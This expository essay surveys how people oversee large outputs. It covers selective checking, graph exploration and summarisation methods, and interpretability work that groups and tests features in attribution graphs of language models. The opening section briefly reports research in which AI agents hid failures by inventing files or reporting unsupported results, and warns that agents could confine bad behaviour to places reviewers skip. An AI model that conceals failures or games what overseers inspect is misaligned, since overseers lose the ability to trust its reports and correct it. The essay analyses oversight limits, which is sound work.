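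How well selective checking works depends on the kind of failure. It may be enough for common mistakes that are easy to reverse, and the stable quality measures at the company He and colleagues studied are consistent with this. One remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose is to plant known errors in the material so that reviewers can measure their own performance. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results.

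Selective checking works much less well for rare, serious failures that nobody anticipated, because a filter finds only things similar to those it was built to look for. Restricting what an agent can do has a similar weakness because, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out, its designers must predict the failures. The problem gets worse if an agent can tell what its overseers are unlikely to inspect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent could learn to confine bad behaviour to places reviewers don't look, and they cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or reporting unsupported results.

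The objection therefore refutes the claim that people must read everything, but not the main argument. A filter or sampling rule determines what the overseer sees, and so limits how good the overseer's judgement can be. The clearest exception is a result that a trusted program can verify completely, as Lean does with a proof, because a person then doesn't need to read most of it.

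## Two ways to make a large graph readable: exploring it in parts and computing a smaller one

A person who can't read a whole graph can explore it one part at a time or read a smaller version that a program has computed. Exploring shows the original nodes and edges, but only a few at once, and the reader has to decide where to look next. The smaller version covers the whole graph but replaces most of the nodes and edges with groups and patterns.

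To compare the two approaches, suppose a company has four programs, a1 to a4, and five databases, b1 to b5, and an edge means that a program may read a database. Every program may read every database, except that a4 may not read b5. The graph has 9 nodes and 4 × 5 − 1 = 19 edges. If we draw the programs in one row and the databases in another, the straight lines between them cross 60 times. Most readers would not notice the missing edge, although it may be the most important fact in the graph if b5 holds passwords.

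### Overview first

*The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996) gives the best-known rule for exploring data: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The user sees the whole collection, zooms in on an interesting region, removes items that don't matter and clicks on single items to read about them. Shneiderman based the rule on experience rather than experiments, after rediscovering it in ten projects.

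According to the paper, a detail view beside the overview can enlarge it by a factor of 3 to 30, and filters should update the screen within a tenth of a second. Details become easy to browse once only a few dozen items are left. Shneiderman also wanted tools to show how items relate, let users extract a subset, and keep a history so that users can retrace their steps, though most prototypes at the time had no history. A history would also record which parts of the graph an overseer had checked.

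The rule works well for a map or a list of films, where people can make sense of the overview. With a large graph, the overview is often a hairball that doesn't show the reader where to zoom. Jankun-Kelly and colleagues call the rule good guidance but warn that naively showing everything first produces dense, unreadable displays. The visualisation researcher Daniel Keim later revised the rule to put analysis before display, so that a program first identifies what is important and the user then explores the result.

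### Starting from one node

*Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand* (van Ham and Perer, 2009) argues that many people don't need an overview of the graph. A fraud analyst wants to know what is connected to a suspicious bank account, and a programmer wants to know what else will break if one piece of code changes. Such users can search for a node, look at the nodes around it and expand the view in whichever direction seems useful.

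The program still has to decide which surroundings to show, since a node may have thousands of neighbours. Van Ham and Perer adapted a formula from Furnas (1986), in *Generalized Fisheye Views*. It gives each node *x* a degree of interest (DOI) that depends on the node *y* the user is looking at:

DOI(*x* | *y*) = importance of *x* − distance between *x* and *y*.

The program shows only the nodes whose score reaches a chosen cut-off. The view therefore includes nearby nodes even if they are minor, but distant nodes only if they are important. Furnas found that people's knowledge often follows the same pattern. Employees of a large corporation, for example, knew the heads of nearby departments but only the vice presidents of remote divisions.

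The formula is easiest to apply to a tree, a graph that branches out from a single root. Furnas counted nodes near the root as more important. One of his example trees has 40 nodes, with three children under each node down to a bottom level of 27. With the focus on a bottom node, the strictest useful cut-off shows only the four nodes from the focus up to the root. The next cut-off adds the siblings of those nodes, for a total of 10, and the one after that shows 22.

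Furnas also applied the formula to a 61-line computer program. An ordinary window showed 23 consecutive lines, many of them arithmetic unrelated to the line the programmer was working on. The DOI view also had 23 lines, but it left out the arithmetic and showed that the line belonged to one of five cases inside the program's main loop.

To test the idea, Furnas asked 20 people to navigate an unfamiliar botanical classification. Each person saw 16 pairs of views of different places in the classification and said which place in each pair came first. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

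| Views in the pair | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary 22-line windows | 52% |
| One ordinary window and one DOI view | 64% |
| Two DOI views | 75% |

Furnas's explanation was that the DOI views contained the structural information needed to answer the question, while the ordinary windows did not. The experiment shows that people use such context when they have it, but not that the formula chooses the best context or works as well for general graphs, where there may be many routes between two nodes.

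In the example of programs and databases, we can use a node's number of edges as its importance and put the focus on a1:

| Nodes | Importance | Distance from a1 | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| a2, a3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| b1, b2, b3, b4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| a4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| b5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With a cut-off of 3, the user sees seven of the nine nodes. Every program on the screen may read every database on the screen, so the graph appears to have no exceptions. The two hidden nodes are a4 and b5, the ends of the missing edge. They are hidden because the missing edge leaves each of them with fewer edges and so a lower importance. A user who started from a4 instead would see every node except b5. Expanding a1 would then add b5, with no edge between it and a4.

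### Exploring three million legal citations

The formula has two further problems on general graphs. A user may not know the name of a good starting node, so van Ham and Perer begin with a text search and give extra interest to nodes that match the search terms. An important node may also lie behind several unimportant ones, so a program that moves outward one step at a time would never reach it. To prevent this, each node can inherit a fraction of the score of its most important neighbour. If the fraction is one half, a node of importance 1 next to a node of importance 10 gets a score of 5, which makes it worth passing through.

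The program then builds the view from the starting node, at each step adding the most interesting node next to those already chosen, until the view reaches a set size. The user can click on any node to bring in a few more of its neighbours. Lines that fade out show where there is more to see, and the program highlights a few of the most promising directions.

Van Ham and Perer tried this on US federal court decisions, a graph of over 300,000 documents and 3.3 million citations. One search, on religion and discrimination, started from a 1980 case about a dismissed employee. There were 2,345 cases within two steps of it, far too many to draw legibly. The program's much smaller selection included *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, an important early ruling on discrimination at work. A simple search would have missed this ruling because it did not contain the search terms and had no direct citation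 link to the starting case.

Another search, for "evolution", showed how context can correct a mistake. The chosen case was seven steps away from the cluster of cases about evolution and creationism, and had matched only because it mentioned the evolution of common law.

These examples show what the method can do, but van Ham and Perer call them anecdotal. Neither was a legal expert, and they recommended long-term studies with people who were. They also found that the program often included heavily cited procedural cases of little legal interest. A particular citation could be hard to find because new cases appeared in order of interest, which might not match what the user wanted.

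Experiments on other tools for exploring large graphs have a similar gap. Yoghourdjian and colleagues point out that most of them did not ask participants to do a task on the whole graph. Success in such an experiment shows that a person can find something with the tool, but not that they understand the whole graph.

### Drawing many edges as one bundle

Edge bundling makes an overview easier to read by drawing lines that go roughly the same way together, like wires in a cable. Jankun-Kelly and colleagues show a map of people moving between US counties. The unbundled lines cover the whole country and leave only its outline visible, while bundling reveals the main east–west and north–south movements.

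Bundling hides which nodes each line connects. Suppose we remove the tangle by drawing all 19 edges of the example as one thick trunk, with the programs joining it at one end and the databases branching off at the other. Both a4 and b5 have lines to the trunk, so a reader who follows them will conclude that a4 may read b5, even though the graph has no edge between them.

Confluent drawing avoids this error because a smooth path without sharp turns connects two nodes if and only if they share an edge. When Jankun-Kelly and colleagues reviewed the technique in 2014, no practical system offered it, and some of the related computational problems were known to be very hard.

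Power graph analysis is similarly exact and was already practical. It puts boxes around groups of nodes, and a line between two boxes means that every node in one has an edge to every node in the other. In the example, one line from a box around a1, a2 and a3 to a box around all five databases covers 15 edges. A second line, from a4 to a smaller box around b1 to b4, covers the other four, so the reader can see that a4 has no access to b5. Jankun-Kelly and colleagues give a larger case, a diagram of the dependencies within a software project, in which 6 lines replaced 39 without losing information.

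### Merging nodes into groups

Reduction methods usually merge groups of nodes into supernodes. According to *Utility-Based Graph Summarization* (2020), grouping is more popular than compressing the graph or removing its less important parts, because users can relate the groups to the original graph. The result depends on the criterion for grouping nodes.

Sometimes the data already contain suitable groups. The PivotGraph tool merges all nodes that share a value for some attribute, such as employees in the same department, and draws weighted edges between the groups. Its designer observed and interviewed five analysts who had used it on their own data for some time. One of their graphs had 521 nodes and 2,671 edges, but the displays had fewer than 100 nodes. Jankun-Kelly and colleagues report that the analysts found new patterns and that all five wanted to keep using the tool. This is encouraging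 but weak evidence, because there were only five analysts and no comparison with another tool. The analysts also knew their data well, which would have helped them recognise what was new.

If there are no useful attributes, a program can look for groups in the edges. Community detection finds sets of nodes with many edges inside each set and few between sets. This suits friendship networks, where a community might be a school or a workplace. It would not separate the programs from the databases in the example, because no edge joins two programs or two databases. Such methods also tend to return a long list of communities without showing which are important or what shape they have, as Koutra, Kang and colleagues (2014) object in *VoG*.

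Motif simplification, which Dunne and Shneiderman introduced in 2013, instead looks for particular patterns, such as cliques (sets of nodes that all have edges to each other), and replaces each one with a compact symbol. The symbol shows which pattern it replaced, which a plain supernode does not. But as *Graph Summarization Methods and Applications* (2016) points out in a comparison with VoG, the patterns have to be exact, and real graphs often contain patterns with a few edges missing.

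A program can also take a random sample of the graph. Sampling can preserve general properties, but it is a poor way to find exceptions. If we randomly keep four of the nine nodes in the example, the chance of keeping both a4 and b5 is 4/9 × 3/8, or one in six. Sampling edges helps even less, because the reader can't tell removed edges from ones that never existed.

### The shortest description that loses nothing

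All these methods need a way to decide whether a summary is good. *Graph Summarization with Bounded Error* (Navlakha, Rastogi and Shrivastava, 2008) uses the minimum description length (MDL) principle, by which the best summary minimises its own length plus the length of the corrections needed to rebuild the original. This total is large when a summary is so coarse that it needs many corrections, or so detailed that it is itself long.

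Their summary consists of supernodes and superedges. A superedge between two supernodes means that every node in one has an edge to every node in the other, apart from any exceptions on a list of corrections. Suppose that *P* edges are possible between two supernodes and *E* of them exist. The program can draw a superedge and list the *P* − *E* missing edges, or draw no superedge and list the *E* existing ones. It picks the cheaper option, so the cost is

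min(*P* − *E* + 1, *E*).

In the example, the programs form one supernode and the databases another. Of the 20 possible edges between them, 19 exist, so recording them takes min(2, 19) = 2 entries, which are one superedge and the correction "not a4 to b5". Together they contain everything in the original 19 edges. The reader also needs to know which nodes are in each supernode, but Navlakha and colleagues don't count this list because it is usually short in comparison.

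Working out the superedges is easy once the groups are fixed. Finding the best groups is much harder, so the program approximates them by starting with single nodes and repeatedly merging the pair that saves the most space. A faster version picks a node at random each time and merges it with its best partner, but it compresses the graph less.

A summary is lossless if a program can rebuild the original graph from it exactly, and lossy if it can't. Navlakha and colleagues define the error of a lossy summary separately for each node, as the number of false neighbours it adds plus the number of true neighbours it omits. The user sets a limit ε, and the error for each node must satisfy

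false neighbours + missing neighbours ≤ ε × true neighbours.

Suppose we delete the correction in the example to save an entry. The rebuilt graph then has a false edge from a4 to b5. This is an error of one quarter for a4, which has four true neighbours, and one third for b5, which has three. The deletion is therefore allowed only if ε is at least one third. Measured over the whole graph, the error would look much less serious, because there is only one false edge against 19 true ones.

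A limit for each node protects nodes with few edges. If ε is 0.1, a node with fewer than ten neighbours can't have any errors, because even one would exceed the limit, while a node with 1,000 neighbours can have up to 100. The limit controls how many edges are wrong but not which ones, so it treats an edge to a password database the same as any other.

In tests, the lossless version took up less than 30% of the original size for a web graph and less than 40% for internet routing data. Allowing a 10% error reduced the size of that version by roughly another tenth. These savings are useful for storage but far too small to help a reader. If the graph of Vivekananda's concepts shrank to 30%, it would still have nearly 16,800 entries, far too many for a readable drawing. In practice, the reader would look at some of the superedges and skip the corrections, so even a lossless summary would lose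 information for them.

### A short list of patterns

VoG, the method of Koutra and colleagues, also uses description length, but it gives the reader a list of patterns instead of a smaller graph. The six types of pattern are full cliques, near cliques, full bipartite cores, near bipartite cores, stars and chains. A bipartite core is two sets of nodes with edges between the sets but not within them. The example as a whole is a near bipartite core. A star is one central node with edges to many others, and a chain is a line of nodes.

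The program first uses another algorithm to break the graph into candidate pieces, which may overlap. It then works out which of the six patterns describes each piece in the fewest bits and ranks the pieces by how many bits they save. Finally, it selects a list of patterns that gives a short total description,

length of the graph = length of the patterns + length of the errors,

where the errors are edges that the patterns miss or wrongly add.

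One test graph linked 1,005 Wikipedia editors who had changed the same sentences of a controversial article. An ordinary drawing showed no clear structure. The program's top ten patterns were eight stars and two near-bipartite cores. The researchers looked up the editors and found that the centres of the stars were mostly administrators who undid vandalism. The cores were "edit wars", in which two groups kept reversing each other's changes. Nobody had asked the program to look for edit wars, and a person who started from one editor might not have recognised the pattern.

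The short lists omit a great deal, however. The table shows the share of edges that the patterns left unexplained:

| Graph | Edges | Top 10 patterns | Top 100 patterns | All patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendships on Flickr | 2,110,078 | 72% | 39% | 4% (28,428 patterns) |
| Emails at the company Enron | 288,364 | 77% | 46% | 2% (3,363 patterns) |
| Wikipedia editors | 2,123 | 51% | 12% | 5% (117 patterns) |

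Ten patterns are easy to read but leave out more than half of each graph's edges. The full lists cover almost everything, but only the Wikipedia list is short enough to read comfortably.

The patterns that save the most bits are also not always the ones a reader would care about. In the Enron graph, nine of the top ten were stars, centred mainly on senior officials such as Kenneth Lay and Jeff Skilling. The other was a near bipartite core formed by emails to 235 recipients about an extramarital affair. It ranked high because so many emails formed a regular pattern, regardless of their content, but it would have been of little use to someone investigating the company's accounting.

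VoG also has three technical weaknesses, according to *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020): it is biased towards stars, doesn't make use of overlapping edges, and gives results that depend on the order in which it considers candidates. Later work by some of the same researchers addresses all three. Another successor drops the fixed vocabulary and handles graphs with labelled nodes and edges, which matters for knowledge graphs because "teaches" and "contradicts" are very different links.

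Koutra and colleagues judged their summaries by the number of bits, the share of edges explained and their own reading of the patterns. They argue that high compression is a sign of understanding, because it means that simple patterns account for much of the graph. But a short description can still be hard to understand or irrelevant to the question. Only a test with readers could show whether seeing the top ten patterns helps people answer questions about the graph.

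### When the reader doesn't know what to look for

To explore a graph, the reader needs a starting point. A fraud analyst with a suspicious account number has one, but an overseer who wants to know whether anything is wrong does not. Exploration is also a poor way to show that something is absent. After 50 views of 25 nodes each, a reader has seen at most 1,250 of the 8,362 concepts in the Vivekananda graph, or 15%. They also can't generalize to the rest as they could from a random sample, because they and the program chose those nodes deliberately.

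Supporters of exploration can reply that the program can guide readers, as Van Ham and Perer's does by highlighting directions to explore. *Multi-Entity Graph Guidance* (von Landesberger and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that directs journalists to relevant parts of a graph of people, organisations and other entities, using both the data and the journalists' preferences. This helps readers who have a general topic but no particular node in mind. But the suggestions usually come from a degree-of-interest function, so they lead to nodes that the function rates highly. If the function measures importance by number of edges, the guidance will tend to pass over an obscure node with only two edges.

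Reduction doesn't need a starting point, but it fixes in advance what counts as important. VoG can report only patterns in its vocabulary, and in most of the experiments it left out pieces with fewer than ten nodes. The nine programs and databases would not have appeared as a pattern of their own, even if the missing edge had been there.

Koutra and colleagues answer that the vocabulary is easy to extend, and that description length shows whether a new pattern is worth adding, because the best vocabulary is the one that compresses the graph most. Users also don't need to set any parameters, so they can't bias the result by choosing them badly. This answers the objection that the vocabulary is arbitrary, but description length is only one measure of importance, and it favours patterns that cover many edges. Navlakha and colleagues concede that the best summary is subjective.

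A lossless summary is less prone to this problem because the exceptions are still in its list of corrections. In the example, that list is the most useful part of the summary because it contains exactly the fact a security reviewer would want. Someone looking for anomalies in a highly regular graph might benefit from reading the corrections before the rest of the summary. In a less regular graph, the list would be too long for this because it would also contain most of the ordinary edges.

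Exploring the graph in parts therefore suits a reader who wants to know about a particular node, while computing a smaller one suits a reader who wants to know what the graph contains. Neither method reliably finds a rare exception of an unknown kind unless the rest of the graph is so regular that the exception stands out.

### Opening supernodes one at a time

The two approaches also work together. A program can build a tree by merging nodes into supernodes and repeatedly merging those into larger ones. The reader starts with the largest groups and opens one at a time, as with folders on a computer. Jankun-Kelly and colleagues describe several such systems, some of which show one region in full detail and the rest in outline.

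Grouping nodes into supernodes can greatly reduce how much a reader has to look at. If every supernode contains ten smaller ones, four levels are enough for the 8,362 Vivekananda concepts, because 10⁴ is 10,000. A reader who opens one group at each level sees ten items per level, or 40 in all. The 937 million nodes of the graph built from Common Crawl would need nine levels, or 90 items. People can read graphs of either size if there aren't too many edges.

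The edges are harder to summarise than the nodes. Navlakha and colleagues' rule draws a superedge between two groups only if more than about half of the possible edges between them exist. Two groups of 836 concepts, each a tenth of the Vivekananda graph, have almost 700,000 possible edges between them. A superedge would require about 350,000 real edges, but the entire graph has only 55,872. The top level would therefore have no superedges between groups, and the corrections would contain all the information about how the groups connect.

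A program can get around this by drawing an edge weighted by the number of real edges it replaces, as PivotGraph does. That makes the summary lossy. In the example, the reader can tell from a weight of 19 that one of the 20 possible edges is missing but not which one, so 20 graphs fit the summary. If the weight were 10, 184,756 graphs would fit. The reader has to open the groups to find out which graph is the real one, and needs some reason to open these groups rather than others.

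That reason usually comes from the names of the groups. Van Ham and Perer object that structural clustering often produces abstract diagrams in which the meaning of a cluster is unclear. They also found that in earlier systems that clustered distant nodes more heavily, the clusters changed substantially whenever the user moved the focus, making it hard to remember where anything was. A fixed tree keeps the clusters stable, but their meaning can still be unclear. Readers can't tell what a supernode called "group 17" contains, and a misleading name may keep them from ever opening the group that matters.

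Language models can write such names, and they can also replace the drawing with prose. Furnas suggested in 1986 that a degree-of-interest view of a network of concepts could be written as ordinary prose, with more detail about nearby ideas than about distant ones. But names and prose will not correct errors in the graph. The Vivekananda graph has many false edges, and both the interest formula and the description length treat a false edge like a true one.

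## A worked case: graphs of what happens inside a language model

Attribution graphs trace one output of an AI model back to the features and input words behind it. They are hard to read even after pruning, so researchers merge the remaining nodes into supernodes and name them. Language models have begun to do both. The simplified graphs are easier to test than most graph summaries, because a researcher can change a group of features inside the running model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

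### From a prompt to a graph

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. It then gives every possible next token a probability. The layers contain many units called neurons, which are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, a "cross-layer transcoder", which uses features to reproduce the work of the language model's neurons. The training penalises the transcoder for using many features at once, so only a few are active on any token. One feature might respond to the word "digital", and another might make "DAG" more likely as the next token.

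To make the graph for one prompt, a program does the following:

1. It runs the prompt and records which features are active on each token.
2. It puts the transcoder in place of the neurons and adds a correction wherever their outputs differ. These corrections become "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
3. It holds the model's attention patterns fixed. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. With these patterns and one other part of the calculation fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum.
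4. It draws an edge from each node *s* to each later node *t* that it affects, with

weight = activity of *s* × strength of the connection from *s* to *t*.

The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens.

The corrections are a substantial part of the graph. Without them, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer research model led to the same next token as the original model on only about half of the test prompts. The corrections make the outputs match exactly by adding whatever was missing, so a match doesn't prove that the features work in the same way as the neurons.

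The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active per token. A ten-token prompt thus starts with about 2,350 feature nodes, which form almost 2.8 million pairs. Not every pair has an edge, because effects run only from earlier layers to later ones and never back to an earlier token. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues report that graphs for short prompts can have millions of edges.

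### Pruning by influence

To prune the graph, the program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, including indirect influence through other nodes. It first takes the absolute value of each edge weight, then rescales the weights of the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. This gives a matrix *A*, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node.

Suppose a graph has one input token T, two features F1 and F2, and one output O. The token is the only input to each feature, so both of those edges get a weight of 1. The edges from F1 and F2 to the output have weights of 4 and −1. Without the sign they add up to 5, so they become 0.8 and 0.2:

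| To \ From | T | F1 | F2 | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **F1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **F2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **O** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. *A* contains all paths of one step, and multiplying *A* by itself gives all paths of two steps. In the example, the only such paths run from T to O, so *A*² has a single entry that isn't zero:

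1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.

No path has three steps, so *A*³ and all higher powers are zero. The total influence along paths of every length is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The expression on the right gives the whole sum with one matrix inversion. In the example, the bottom row of *B* shows an influence on the output of 1 for the token, 0.8 for F1 and 0.2 for F2.

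The program then keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, by default 80%. If we rank only the two features, F1 reaches 80% by itself and the program removes F2. (The published pseudocode ranks tokens and features together. In a graph this small, the token would account for half the total and the program would remove F1 too, but a single token has much less effect in a graph with hundreds of features.) Because the program ignores signs, it can keep a feature that strongly suppresses an answer as well as one that strongly promotes it.

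The program then selects from the remaining edges in a similar way. It scores each edge by multiplying its rescaled weight by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the edges that make up 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues call both thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the graphs manageable without losing the important paths.

These settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. One prompt that ends in an acronym shows how the result depends on the node threshold. Completeness here is roughly the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from error nodes or removed ones, with influential nodes weighted more heavily.

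| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it small enough to draw but lowers its completeness by 0.17. The prompt was short and easy, however. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

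### Supernodes made by hand

The next step is to merge features that do the same job. When the 18-layer model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it continues with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to a different spelling or context. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merged them into one supernode.

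The final drawing has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. A reader can follow the drawing in about a minute.

The right way to group features depends on the prompt. In a graph about Michael Jordan, the researchers put one feature into the "Michael Jordan" supernode although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy", and for another prompt it would belong in a different group. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar outputs or similar edges, but no single method produced all the groups they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* puts the manual work at one to two researcher-hours per graph, so annotating a thousand graphs would take one person at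 least six months of full-time work.

### Testing a group by suppressing it

A supernode is a hypothesis that certain features do a certain job together. To test it, researchers change the activity of those features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed the sign of each feature's activity and checked the effect on the other supernodes and the output. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its first letter. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the supernode that promotes "DA", as the drawing predicts.

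The researchers also tested the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the graph, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The test supports the separation into two kinds of path, but not an exact account of how the model produces the last digit.

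In these tests, suppressing one feature nearly always weakens another if the graph has a direct edge from the first to the second, because the researchers computed that edge from the same fixed connections that they use in the test. Checking whether the effect reaches later features and the output is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues also often chose the range of layers in which suppression had the largest effect, and sometimes had to push features well beyond zero to change the output. Their tests therefore provide good evidence that a group of features matters, but weaker evidence of how much it matters.

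Two broader checks gave mixed results. In the first, the researchers switched off every feature in turn across 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a fairly high rank correlation, 0.72, with the influence the graph predicted. In the second, they made the same changes in the original model and in the version with the transcoder. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

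### Grouping features by what affects them and what they affect

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates everything from the graph to the written labels. It uses the model's own neurons as nodes, although the method also works with transcoder features. For each neuron and prompt, the program computes an attribution profile, which lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

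The program then compares every pair of neurons. It computes the cosine similarity of their input lists, *a*, and of their output lists, *c*. This measure is 1 for lists with the same proportions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. After setting negative values to zero, the program combines the two with the harmonic mean,

similarity = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*),

and averages the result over all prompts in which both neurons appear. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so that *a* is 0.9, but they promote different words, so that *c* is only 0.1. An ordinary average would be 0.5, while the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, the similarity is zero. This keeps neurons with opposite effects out of the same group, where they would partly cancel out.

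Spectral clustering then treats the similarities as edge weights and divides the neurons into groups, much as community detection does. With 16 groups, 0.1% of neuron pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method applied to the same profiles. The researchers still have to choose the number of groups.

Arora and colleagues name the groups by building on a method that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for single neurons. An "explainer" model is given examples of a neuron's activity and writes a description. A "simulator" model then uses only the description and the text to predict how active the neuron will be on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. In ADAG, both models work on the averaged profiles of a whole group.

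Arora and colleagues compared machine-written descriptions with a human expert's on eight hand-made supernodes from a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The average scores were almost equal for the input side (0.78 for the human and 0.77 for the machine), and the machine scored much higher for the output side (0.81 against 0.65). But the machine's score was the best of 20 attempts for each supernode, and another language model did the scoring. The comparison shows that language models can write useful labels cheaply, but it does not show that the labels would help a person understand the graph better.

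The groups also passed some suppression tests. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers switched off a group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%. Most of the other groups had little effect when switched off individually, so the tests provide little evidence about whether their labels are right.

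### Grouping features by how they respond to new prompts

A feature's activity on one prompt can be misleading. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature that promotes "capital" as the next word. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it peaks on "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. In other sentences it peaks on "the" or "as", always just before "capital".

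Probe prompting is a systematic way to find this out. A language model writes four or five short sentences about the concepts in the original prompt, and a program measures how every feature responds to each. Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a single word, detecting a family of related words, responding diffusely to a relationship, or promoting an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Because each decision comes from a numerical threshold, a researcher can look up why a feature is in a group and correct the assignment, which is harder when a language model has done the grouping.

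Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. With a prompt about Fort Wayne, for example, they suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital and amplified the features for Minnesota and its capital. The model then answered "St. Paul" instead of "Indianapolis". They compared the swaps with two controls. In one, they changed the same number of random features in the same layers. In the other, they chose features only by their influence in the graph.

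| Question about | Swaps tried | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The success rates for the labelled groups are best-case figures, because they use the best combination of groups and the best strength for each swap. With one fixed setting, only 31.5% of the swaps between states worked. But the controls mostly failed even at their best strength, so the labels carry information that influence alone does not.

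Dallas was the only prompt with a hand-made graph for comparison. With Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point, the automatic groups did about as well as the hand-made ones, producing the swap for 40 states compared with 38. The person grouped only 21 features into five supernodes, while the program grouped 458 into eight.

Failed swaps can reveal a wrong label. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change the founder of the company behind Windows into the founder of Oculus, they amplified groups labelled as the company Oculus. The model began to produce "Rift", an Oculus product. Birardi and Paulo suggest that these groups represent the product more than the company, which a reader of the labelled graph would have had no reason to suspect.

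The method has so far worked on one model and one type of question, in which the model must first recall an intermediate fact. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on trial graphs and did not measure how much the choice of thresholds affects the results. The rules also depend on a list of English words such as "is" and "the", and they failed on a French prompt until the researchers added French words.

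### Letting a language model sort the features

The simplest approach is to describe each feature in words and ask a language model to sort the descriptions. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, GPT-5 mini first writes a short description of each feature from five text examples and the words that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. It may leave features ungrouped if they seem irrelevant. It isn't given the graph's edges or the layer and token that each feature belongs to.

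This costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585. The researchers tested it on 100 questions like the Dallas one, in which the model has to work out an unnamed state or country before it can name the capital. The method produced a supernode for that intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed features for the step that were in the graph, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. Suppressing the intermediate supernodes made the right answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, even for questions the model had originally got wrong.

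The researchers also compared the automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. They gave a language model a group's description and ten features, only one of which belonged to the group. The model picked the right feature 67% of the time for human groups and 93% for automatic ones, compared with 22% for random groups. When the automatic method sorted only the top 50 features, which made its groups closer in size to the human ones, the score was 81%. In a similar test with text examples, human and automatic groups scored about the same.

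These scores probably overstate the machine's advantage. The nine wrong options came from features outside any group, so if a method groups every relevant feature, the wrong options are all irrelevant and easier to rule out. People may also merge features that look different but play the same part in the prompt, as with the "synergy" feature, which would lower their score on a test based on descriptions. Birardi and Paulo also cite work by Heap and colleagues in which descriptions of features scored about as well for models with random, untrained weights as for trained ones, so a good description score needs support from suppression tests.

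When labels take little effort to produce, researchers can search many graphs for something surprising. The researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, had another language model rate how interesting each one was, and looked at the ten highest-rated themselves. Two were interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Groups about rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests that it had in some sense already planned for a river. In the other, several categories of Academy Award were active at the same time before the model settled on one.

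Labelling the graphs automatically would have cost about $50, at $0.05 each, while labelling them by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The search shows that the filter can find something worth reading, but nobody can tell how much it missed without checking some of the other 990 graphs.

### What the simplified drawings leave out

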